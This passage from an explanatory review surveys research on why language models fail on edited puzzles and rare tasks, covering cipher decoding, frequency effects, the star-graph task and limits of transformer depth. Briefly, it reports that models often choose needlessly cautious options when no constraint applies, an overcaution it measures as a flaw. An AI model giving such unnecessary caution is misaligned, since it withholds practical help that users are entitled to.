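GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. In CORE-100, it chose the right action 47 percent of the time when an object had to be present, and essentially every time for the other four kinds of condition. Llama 4 Scout got 28 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got everything right. These percentages are rough because only 16 of the 100 pairs require an object to be present, but the gap is wide in both tests.

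The viral question therefore makes models look worse at handling unstated conditions in general than they are, though it does point to a real weakness. The study doesn't explain why presence is harder. Questions of the other kinds may be easier because they tend to mention the fact that causes the problem, such as a safe weighing 500 pounds or a tyre being flat. "The car wash is five minutes away" doesn't mention that the car must come along, so the model has to work that out from the purpose of the trip.

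For 19 of the scenarios, the team also wrote versions with a strong, medium or weak cue towards the wrong answer. In the car-wash family, the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door", a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. Average accuracy was 70 percent with the strong cue, 76 percent with the medium one and 84 percent with the weak one. This supports the idea that surface cues make models more likely to answer wrongly. It doesn't show that models reason better when the cue is weaker, because most people would drive two miles even for an errand that doesn't require the car, such as getting coffee.

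The models averaged 74 percent on the HOB rewrites without a constraint, ten points less than on the questions with one. The rankings nearly reversed. GPT-OSS-120B came last of the 14 when a constraint applied, with 71 percent, and second when it didn't, with 87 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89 percent with a constraint and 63 percent without. As with the gift card, however, the rewrites change many words besides the constraint. Only 4 of a sample of 100 would have met CORE-100's rules on length and similarity.

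Marking is another weakness. Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, marked all 70,000 replies. Two people re-marked 300 of them and agreed with it about 90 percent of the time on average, but one of them agreed only 75 percent of the time on replies to questions without a constraint. A marker that expects a constraint may find one that isn't there. In a later check, GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint when it marked CORE-100 answers. It misjudged 95 of 120 answers to versions where that constraint no longer applied, but got all 120 right with neutral instructions. CORE-100 avoids this problem by making the model choose one of two options, so a simple program can read its answer, but a forced choice is less like the advice a user would ask for.

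### Telling the model to state the task first

If models know the condition but don't bring it up, an instruction to think about the goal might help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with STAR, a formula from job-interview coaching. The model had to describe the situation, state the task the user needed to accomplish, choose an action that would accomplish it, and state the result. It scored zero with no system prompt and zero when given only the role of an expert adviser. With the role and STAR together, it answered "drive" in 17 of 20 trials.

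In all 17 successes, the model's line describing the task was about the car, for example getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, the line was about the person. Jo's explanation is that once the model has written that the car needs to get there, every later token builds on that statement. This fits how models generate text, but the order of the words doesn't prove it, because a model already inclined to answer "drive" may also be more likely to write a task line about the car.

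STAR worked much better than telling the model that the car was in the driveway, which had produced only six right answers in 20. Added clauses removed most of the errors in CORE-100, but those clauses state the prerequisite itself, while Jo's facts gave the car's location and left the model to infer that the car had to move.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* found that the short STAR instruction worked alone but mostly failed inside longer system prompts. A further 100 trials of STAR alone on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all gave the right answer. The longer prompts were two versions of the interview-coaching program's own prompt, which runs to more than 60 lines, with different user profiles. The proposed reason for the failures is that the long prompt also tells the model to "Lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, so the model states its answer before it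 has worked anything out. In a separate manual test, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

That is a single reply, and the follow-up didn't test the explanation by removing the answer-first instruction or moving STAR elsewhere. It also didn't run Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have answered "drive" 100 times anyway. The follow-up also withdraws part of the story behind the first study. The program's original "drive" answer, which prompted the investigation, couldn't be reproduced and probably had little to do with STAR.

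The scoring in the follow-up illustrates the ambiguity that Li and colleagues describe. For the profile that produced six "drive" answers, a program also searched the replies for any mention that the car had to be at the car wash. Seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those recommended driving. The other four "drive" answers did not mention the constraint, unless the program missed an unusual phrasing.

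Neither study included a question for which walking was the right answer. STAR may have led the model to take the car into account, or it may have made the model more likely to say "drive" for any trip. One set of gift-card trials would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

### Prompting under paired scoring

Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100. One told the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions that the goal requires, and one to break the goal into steps or resources, which is the closest to STAR. They tried each on Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, which makes twelve comparisons that they had planned in advance. If none of the instructions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one apparently significant result at the usual 5 percent level would be

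$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

so the team used a stricter threshold. Only one improvement passed it. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06, though that result didn't pass the stricter threshold either.

A fourth instruction, outside the planned twelve, would have seemed harmless if tested only on questions with a constraint. The model had to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, and check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed when a constraint applied, but when none did, the model chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often than before.

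These results are compatible with Jo's. None of the four models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't improve on the constrained questions because it already had them all right. GPT-5.4 is a better test because it got only 47 percent of the questions about presence right, and those questions accounted for almost all its errors on constrained questions. Yet each of the three instructions raised its overall $p_A$ by only 0.004. Even if the whole gain came from the presence questions, its score on them would have risen only to about 50 percent. Making a model state the goal may fix the car-wash question for one model without being a general remedy.

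Prompting had helped more on the looser 500-prompt test. With an instruction to list the necessary conditions, GPT-5.4 went from 66 to 75 percent on a strict score that requires ten right answers out of ten, and it improved both with and without a constraint. Llama 4 Scout went from 51 to 58 percent overall, but it fell from 67 to 57 percent on the questions with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with. On the matched pairs, by contrast, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04. The difference between the tests could come from the tighter matching, the forced choice or the marking, and the study doesn't separate these.

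### From behaviour to cause

*The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames next-token prediction. It argues that a question about whether to walk or drive 100 metres resembles discussions of fitness, the environment and walkable cities, where the usual answer is to walk, and that text about taking an object somewhere to be serviced is rarer. Tang gives much the same explanation. The distance sweep fits this explanation fairly well, since the models' preference depends on distance in the same way for both errands and only weakly on the reason for the trip.

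But none of these studies measured how often such texts recommend walking, or varied how familiar the wording was while keeping the problem the same. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. They show that the constraint shifts the answer without determining it, which could have several causes.

Post-training is one of them. All seven models in the sweep had been through it, so their tendency to recommend short walks could come from pretraining, from people who rated such advice highly, or from both. The source of the unnecessary caution in CORE-100 is even harder to identify. Raters may well prefer an assistant that tells people to hire movers, but advice on the internet is often cautious too.

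The models may also fail because they use too little computation. The sweep did not let the models reason before answering, and the team left each model's reasoning at its default setting for CORE-100. Tang compared models with and without extended thinking, which raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points and lowered scores in some categories. Each category had only five questions, so these results are weak evidence about the car wash question in particular.

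Running the distance sweep on both a pretrained model and the assistant built from it would separate some of these possibilities. If the car-wash curve followed the coffee curve only after post-training, pretraining would not be the cause.

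## Predicting errors from how common a text is

Researchers can test the autocomplete explanation more directly than the car-wash studies did by first measuring how common a text or task is. If pretraining shapes a model's answers, the model should make fewer mistakes with common text than with rare text, even when the text's frequency has no bearing on the right answer. For example, the procedure for reversing a list of words is the same whether the result is an ordinary sentence or gibberish.

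McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran this test in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (October 2024), first released as a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, in 2023. Autoregression is the technical name for next-token prediction. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. These models are all old and none is a reasoning model, so the percentages don't describe today's assistants.

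The group predicted that accuracy would depend on how probable the right answer is, how probable the input is, and how common the task is in internet text. The table gives one GPT-4 result for each prediction.

| What varies | Task | Likely or common (% correct) | Unlikely or rare (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Reverse a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Probability of the input | Put a sentence into a simple cipher | 21 | 11 |
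| How common the task is | Translate into Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |

McCoy and colleagues expected the rarity of the input to matter least, because a model that knows a method can often apply it to new material. On most tasks, the input's rarity had little or no effect. The big exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, which a model can't work out and must have seen. This pattern supports their theory better than a general finding that rare things are harder would, because they also predicted where rarity would hardly matter.

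The group chose tasks on which it expected mistakes, because a model that gets everything right can't show an effect. The evidence is therefore in the comparisons, and the overall failure rates mean little.

### Decoding a simple cipher

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers. You decode a message by shifting every letter back, whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences it was given and only 13 percent of the unlikely ones.

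The likely sentences came from news articles, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less likely sentences, the group replaced some of the words so that the result was grammatical but odd, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" It then shuffled those words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The last two sentences contain the same words, so unusual spellings can't explain a difference between them. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more accurate as the right answer became more probable.

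In another test, the group changed a single word of a likely sentence before encoding it. The correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. This example is flawed because rot-13 turns the "t" of "chanted" into a "g", so a model that copied that letter without decoding it would also write "changed". But this coincidence can't explain the result over the whole set.

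### How a probable wrong answer can win

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine new evidence with what was already probable:

$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{sentence}) \times P(\text{sentence})$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a sentence fits the coded letters. The second, the prior, is how probable the sentence is before considering the code. For a perfect decoder, every wrong sentence has a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no influence. A language model decodes imperfectly, so several sentences can have a likelihood above zero, and the model's choice among them depends partly on the prior.

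Suppose that the coded letters make "chanted" 20 times as probable as "changed", but that "changed" is 100 times as probable in this sentence to begin with. The odds in favour of the right word are

$$\frac{20}{1} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5}$$

so it wins about one time in six. If the two words were equally probable to begin with, the right one would win 20 times in 21. The model reads the letters equally well in both cases. If it read them much better, and the letters favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the right word would win 99 percent of the time in spite of the unfavourable prior. A better decoder should therefore make fewer of these mistakes even if its expectations about English stay the same.

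These numbers are invented, and "one time in six" assumes a program samples the answer. McCoy and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so a model with odds of 1 to 5 would get this sentence wrong on every attempt.

When a model can barely decode a message, the likelihoods of the possible answers are nearly equal, so the prior determines the output. For example, one message used a shift of 10, which is rare, and its correct decoding was a sentence about a professor who founded a university and a newspaper. GPT-4 instead answered with "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow it in *Hamlet*.

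Relying on a prior is often sensible. A person reading a smudged letter does the same, and it helps more often than it hurts because most messages are fairly ordinary. It hurts when somebody has deliberately written an unlikely message, such as an edited version of a famous riddle. The changed word is evidence for the new version, but everything the model has memorised favours the old one. This account fits well with the memory test on riddles, where better recall of a riddle went with more mistakes on its edited version. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a similar theory for a choice between two answers, using counts from the training text to estimate the priors.

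### Are rare tasks simply harder?

There are 25 possible shifts. The most common in C4, a public collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of those three shifts and less than 3 percent for each of the other 22. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though it also did best at 13.

A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, but it also gives the same result forwards or backwards, because the alphabet has 26 letters. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode a shift of 13 correctly but will get a shift of 12 wrong, which may exaggerate the difference in accuracy. Neither this symmetry nor the size of the shift can explain why GPT-4 could manage shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

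The group found a similar difference in arithmetic. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which takes the same steps but has no particular use.

Pig Latin allows an even closer comparison. To turn English into Pig Latin, you move the consonants at the start of a word to the end and add "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". People disagree about words that start with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues counted how often each ending appeared in descriptions of Pig Latin in the Pile, another large public collection of text. They found "-way" 68 times, "-ay" 46, "-yay" 26 and "-hay" eight. They also tested "-say", which never appeared. Models tended to translate into Pig Latin better with the more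 common endings, and the choice of ending had a significant effect for every model except Llama 3. Adding "-say" is no harder than adding "-way", which strongly counters the objection that rare tasks are more difficult.

Other comparisons are less convincing because the rarer task may also be harder for other reasons. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer, but someone who only knows the usual order has to sort the list and then reverse it. The models were also better at making acronyms from first letters than from second letters, but tokens may obscure a word's second letter more than its first. This is less of a concern because the group checked that the models could spell the words in their vocabulary.

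When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, so a list of 30 words could be easier than one of 29. A model that loses count and guesses a round number can be right only when the answer is round, so the models probably weren't counting any better at 30. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in text than with the number's size (absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.70).

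### What changed with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. They found that accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

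The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. In five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on both tasks in each pair, while every older model showed a large difference on at least some pairs. But o1's high scores left little room for a difference, so the group made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, o1 did equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better on 13 when the answer was unlikely. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a likely answer can make up for weaker performance on a rare shift.

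OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it used. On acronyms, o1 got 100 percent right with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rare cipher than for the common one, while the other three pairs showed almost no difference. Rarity can make a model use more tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

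The improvement might come from writing out the steps, from rewards for correct answers, or from practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI introduced o1 with an example of deciphering, so such puzzles may well have been in its training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability can still influence o1 because it generates its reasoning token by token, and because it may rate the more probable answer as more plausible when it compares possible answers.

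A small later test gives some evidence of the second. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B messages that decode to nonsense words. It often treated its decoding as a possible mistake because the result wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek R1 also treated its decoding as a possible mistake on the one message they tried, but gave the correct answer. It then failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. Four of those answers were correct except that two neighbouring letters were swapped.

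Musawi and Lu's main results are for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. The table shows its accuracy when it was free to explain its work. Each percentage is based on 25 texts.

| Task | Shift of 3 (%) | Shift of 6 (%) | Shift of 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode into English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decode into nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encode English words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encode nonsense words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

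GPT-4o was much better at producing English than nonsense, and for English words it was best at the common shift of 3. Tokenization may explain part of the difference between the first two rows, because invented words usually break into odd tokens. Shuffled sentences avoid this problem. GPT-4o wrote out its steps when it decoded but not when it encoded, which could explain much of the difference between those tasks.

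Two other cipher tests from 2025 broadly agree with these results. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models generally decode familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than less structured text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a rarer cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, did better still, so reasoning is only one way to improve. Neither test repeats the full set of comparisons or includes a model from 2026.

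### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. Another task used a made-up programming language, identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In a chess task, the model had to say whether an opening was legal if the knights and bishops had swapped starting places.

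A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked the new rule, so Wu and colleagues included a simpler question to check that it had understood. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did considerably worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 also did worse, with or without an instruction to think step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, so their abilities partly carried over to the new rules.

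All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ordinary base 10 but which programmers use far less. If the models were failing because an unfamiliar base is harder to work in, base 8 should give them about as much trouble as base 9. Guitar chords gave a similar result. Of the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a popular one that lowers the lowest string.

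Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, but GPT-4 still did substantially worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10. GPT-3.5 also did worse at writing programs that draw an object when the object had to be upside down. Only 62 percent of those programs were valid, compared with 99 percent for the normal upright version.

Some of the changed tasks are inherently harder. To find a note of a tune in an unusual key, a musician may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they can't know how often the models saw each rule in training. They judged which bases and tunings were common but, unlike McCoy's group, didn't count how often each appeared.

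People are better at familiar tasks too. Most of us would make mistakes in base 9 if we had to answer at once. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could manage it with enough time, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that people can carry a method from one shift to another more easily than models can, but neither group tested people. This objection weakens the link between these errors and next-token prediction in particular, though it does little to weaken the claim that familiarity causes them. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models text would likely be sensitive to how probable a word sequence is, and any system that learns statistically would likely be sensitive to how common a task is.

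### Counting numbers in the training text

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish what they train their models on, so frequencies in C4 or the Pile are only estimates of those in GPT-4's or Claude's training text. This is a small problem when one cipher is a hundred times as common as another, since it is probably the more common one in the real training text too. It is a bigger problem when the difference is small, or when a company may have trained its model on the task in post-training. For models with public training text, researchers can count the frequencies directly.

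Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J, an open model that its developers had pretrained on the Pile and not turned into an assistant. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Their measure is the difference in accuracy between the tenth of numbers that are most frequent and the tenth that are least frequent:

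$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top }10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }10\%}$$

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right overall, and the accuracy gap between common and rarer numbers was 77.6 points. On addition, it got 88.2 percent right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often.

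A gap of 77.6 points is much too large for frequency alone to explain. Small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are common in text and also easy to multiply by. The first number in each problem was below 100, so the most frequent tenth of these numbers probably includes several small or round ones. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow that other factors may contribute. Comparing neighbouring numbers gives more persuasive evidence. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 is more frequent. The two numbers are almost the same size, though 24 also has more factors and is the number of hours in a day.

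Their results for converting units of time suggest when frequency stops mattering. Converting decades into years only requires adding a zero. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 76.5 percent of these conversions right, with a gap of 38.8 points. With eight examples, it got 99.6 percent right and the gap disappeared. For converting years into months, however, accuracy was only 56.7 percent even with 16 examples, and the gap was still 58.7 points. GPT-J apparently learned a rule that worked for any number of decades, but did not learn one for months. Perfect scores leave no room for a gap, but a model can only get every case right if it has learned the rare ones too.

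GPT-J was not trained as an assistant, so its dependence on frequency can't come from post-training. GPT-4 and the other chatbots in McCoy's study were post-trained and showed similar effects. Together, these results suggest that the tendency starts in pretraining and persists through later training, although none of this work followed one model through both stages.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small model whose training text is public, on factual questions. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer was frequent in the training text as when it was rare. Frequency also helped when the prompt included a passage to answer from, where remembering the answer should matter less. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), by contrast, tested what models infer about unfamiliar things from connecting words such as "because", and found no significant correlation between frequency and performance.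 Frequency therefore doesn't predict every kind of error. It seems to matter most when the model has to recall something or lacks a dependable method.

### What 98 percent of the variance means

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how well simple statistics account for a model's predictions in ordinary text. They took sentences from the web that weren't in the models' training data and recorded the probability each model assigned to a particular word in each sentence. They predicted these probabilities from how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. These three measures explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities from word to word.

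This may look like proof that language models are little more than autocomplete, but a puzzle can turn on a word that the other 2 percent includes. Suppose that the logarithms of a model's word probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and therefore a variance of 9. The unexplained 2 percent is then 0.18 per word on average. If all of it came from one word in a hundred, the unexplained variance for those words would be

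$$\frac{0.18}{0.01} = 18, \qquad \sqrt{18} \approx 4.2 \text{ nats}$$

For those words, the heuristics' predictions would typically be wrong by a factor of about 70, easily enough to change an answer. The real errors may be spread more evenly, but we can't tell from the overall percentage. Most words in web text are also much easier to predict from nearby words than the answer to an edited riddle is.

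The figure is also the highest among many models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Michaelov and colleagues tested pretrained models on single words, so their results don't cover assistants or reasoning models. A match with simple statistics doesn't show that a model computes them, since good predictions of ordinary text will usually agree with those statistics.

Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of pretraining. Early on, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word is. Later they followed how common pairs of words are, then longer sequences, and matched the simpler statistics less closely. This decline was greater in the larger models.

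## Theory, and small models trained from scratch

Counts of words and numbers tie a model's errors to its training text, but they can't settle whether next-token prediction has to produce such errors. In principle it doesn't. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

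This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any text. If someone never made mistakes on puzzles, a perfect next-token predictor of their writing wouldn't make any either. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument perhaps the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

Critics use "next-token prediction" to refer to three different problems. The training objective may reward a shortcut, so the model never learns the right method. Writing one token at a time may cause errors even in a model that has learned the method, because it has to build on its own earlier mistakes. And the network may do too little computation before each token, however it was trained. These problems need different remedies, and a model can have one without the others.

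### Do small errors add up?

The best-known theoretical objection, which people associate with Yann LeCun, is about writing one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a chance e of being wrong. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no mistake is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With e = 0.01 and 200 tokens, only 13 percent of answers would be free of mistakes. The formula is the same as for long calculations, with tokens in place of steps, and models do get worse on longer puzzles. But LeCun concludes much more broadly that any model that writes this way will go wrong if the answer is long enough.

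The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely in every answer. Suppose instead that nine answers in ten have no risk of error, and that each token in the tenth has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 1 percent per token, but now 90 percent of the answers are right. Real errors probably cluster like this, since some questions are much harder for a model than others.

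The formula also assumes that a mistake is final. A model that caught and repaired nine mistakes in ten would have an effective error rate of 0.001, and about 82 percent of its 200-token answers would be right. Accuracy would still fall with length, but more slowly. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a separate program could check the answer, go back to before the mistake and try something else. In ordinary prose there are many good ways to continue, so an unexpected word may do no harm.

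Longer answers can also be more accurate. When deciphering messages, o1 wrote out long reasoning and GPT-4 didn't, and o1 got far more of them right. The extra tokens gave o1 more chances to make a mistake, but they made each later step easier.

The argument that errors accumulate as a model generates text has little to do with brittle failures on short questions. If accumulation were the main cause of errors, one-word answers such as "Walk" should be the least likely to be wrong.

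### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own objection is to teacher forcing, the practice of always giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training, even where it would have written something else. They argue that this can stop a model from learning a simple method in the first place, and they designed a small path-finding task to demonstrate it.

The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several branches of equal length leading away from a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, which is the end of one branch. It has to write the path from start to goal. A small example in Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three branches. The start is 4, the goal is 7, and the connections are

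$$9 \to 1,\; 10 \to 6,\; 8 \to 2,\; 2 \to 7,\; 1 \to 3,\; 4 \to 8,\; 4 \to 5,\; 5 \to 10,\; 4 \to 9$$

The easy way is to work backwards from the goal. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7.

A model in training doesn't need to do this for most of the path. When it predicts the third number, its input already includes 4 and 8, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the number after the arrow. It can get the 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Because looking up one connection is simple, the model learns it early, and the later nodes then contribute almost nothing to the loss.

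Copying doesn't work for the first step, because three connections start with 4. To choose 8, the model has to trace the whole branch back from 7. If it can't, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the d branches, for a loss of $\ln d$, or 1.10 nats with three branches. That remaining loss gives very little guidance. Suppose tracing back takes four operations, the network could learn any of ten operations at each point, and only one of the $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations finds the right branch. A network with three of the four operations right still guesses, so its loss is the same as if it had none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this under assumptions that make learning a blind search. Real training isn't quite that blind, so the proof helps explain why the task might be hard but doesn't show that no model can learn it.

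Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer (the architecture behind nearly all chatbots), the larger pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they found the path only about as often as if they had picked a branch at random, which is half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five. When given a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that branch to its end in nearly every setting, whether or not it led to the goal.

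Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch could learn the task, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. The second change hid the correct earlier nodes during training, which made copying impossible. By Frydenlund's count, this worked in only five of 15 experiments, but where it did, the model also learned the first step, which it had failed to learn before.

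### How much of the failure is due to next-token training?

Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with a smaller transformer, and none of the 11 runs succeeded for any number of branches from two to five. When Frydenlund trained the model to give only the first node, so that there was nothing to copy, every run still failed. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut. The shortcut wastes the rest of the path, which might have helped. The shuffled list also causes trouble. All the runs succeeded when each branch's connections were in order and the question came before the graph.

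Five months later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let models learn the task with shuffled connections and ordinary next-token training. One change let the goal be any node on a branch instead of only the last, and another varied the branch lengths in the training graphs. Both add problems that need only a step or two, and the model can extend what it learns from them to longer branches. None of the changes worked well on large graphs, but the results are enough to refute the claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of search. Frydenlund also doubts that the problem carries over to richer tasks such as writing a story. Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested, without testing it, that models would invent a story's conflicts first and then force a resolution onto them.

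The original failure isn't quite total either. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained a transformer with 1.6 million weights on branches of one fixed length and asked it only for the first node. When each branch had three nodes after the start, the model learned to choose the right branch for most numbers of branches, but it failed abruptly when each had four. Earlier experimenters had missed this because they hadn't tried such short branches. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Abulhair Saparov and others in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

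Other researchers have changed the objective, with mixed results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares several objectives on star graphs. With five branches of length five, it reports perfect accuracy only for a model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. Predicting four tokens at once wasn't enough to reach that accuracy. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested models that can fill in blanks in any order, rather than only from left to right, and some training runs succeeded while others stalled. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the usual objective and instead inserted later nodes into the training text as subgoals. The resulting model could complete a graph with two long branches by writing its own subgoal first.

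The star graph is good evidence that next-token training can miss a simple method, but fairly poor evidence that this failure is inevitable. The problem also differs from the one with edited riddles, because the nodes are random numbers, so no branch is more familiar than another, and the model has seen many graphs like the one in the test. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this contrast when they discuss McCoy's work on rare tasks.

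### How much a model can compute before it writes

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token, however hard the question is. For example, a puzzle might give five numbered cups in a row and a list of swaps, such as "swap the second and fourth cups", then ask for the final order. To answer without writing out intermediate steps, the model must process the entire list in the same number of layers, whether it contains ten swaps or ten thousand. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, and the network's numbers have limited precision, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

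The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order after each swap. It starts with 1 2 3 4 5, writes 1 4 3 2 5 after the first swap, and continues from there. Each new line depends only on the line before it and one swap. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Guhao Feng and colleagues, proved more generally that transformers that write out intermediate steps can solve problems they can't solve when they have to answer immediately. The model succeeds here by writing one token at a time, which is the source of the trouble in LeCun's argument.

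Binghui Peng told Quanta Magazine that his team had proved a single-layer transformer can't solve certain tasks with several linked steps if it has fewer weights than the problem's size in bits. Modern language models have scores of layers, though, and Peng said the proof isn't easy to extend.

Star graphs make it possible to compare this theory with what models actually learn. A network can trace a branch faster than one step per layer. If one layer links 4 → 8 with 8 → 2, and 2 → 7 with the connection after it, the next layer can join the two pairs into a chain of four. In the best case the length doubles each time, so after k rounds it is

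$$2^k$$

and three rounds are enough for eight steps. Frydenlund proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the branch length is sufficient. Real models fall well short of this. Xu and colleagues looked for the longest branch on which a model could choose the first node better than chance, without writing any intermediate steps.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch (nodes after the start) |
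|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Extra training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Extra training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Extra training on the task | 5 |
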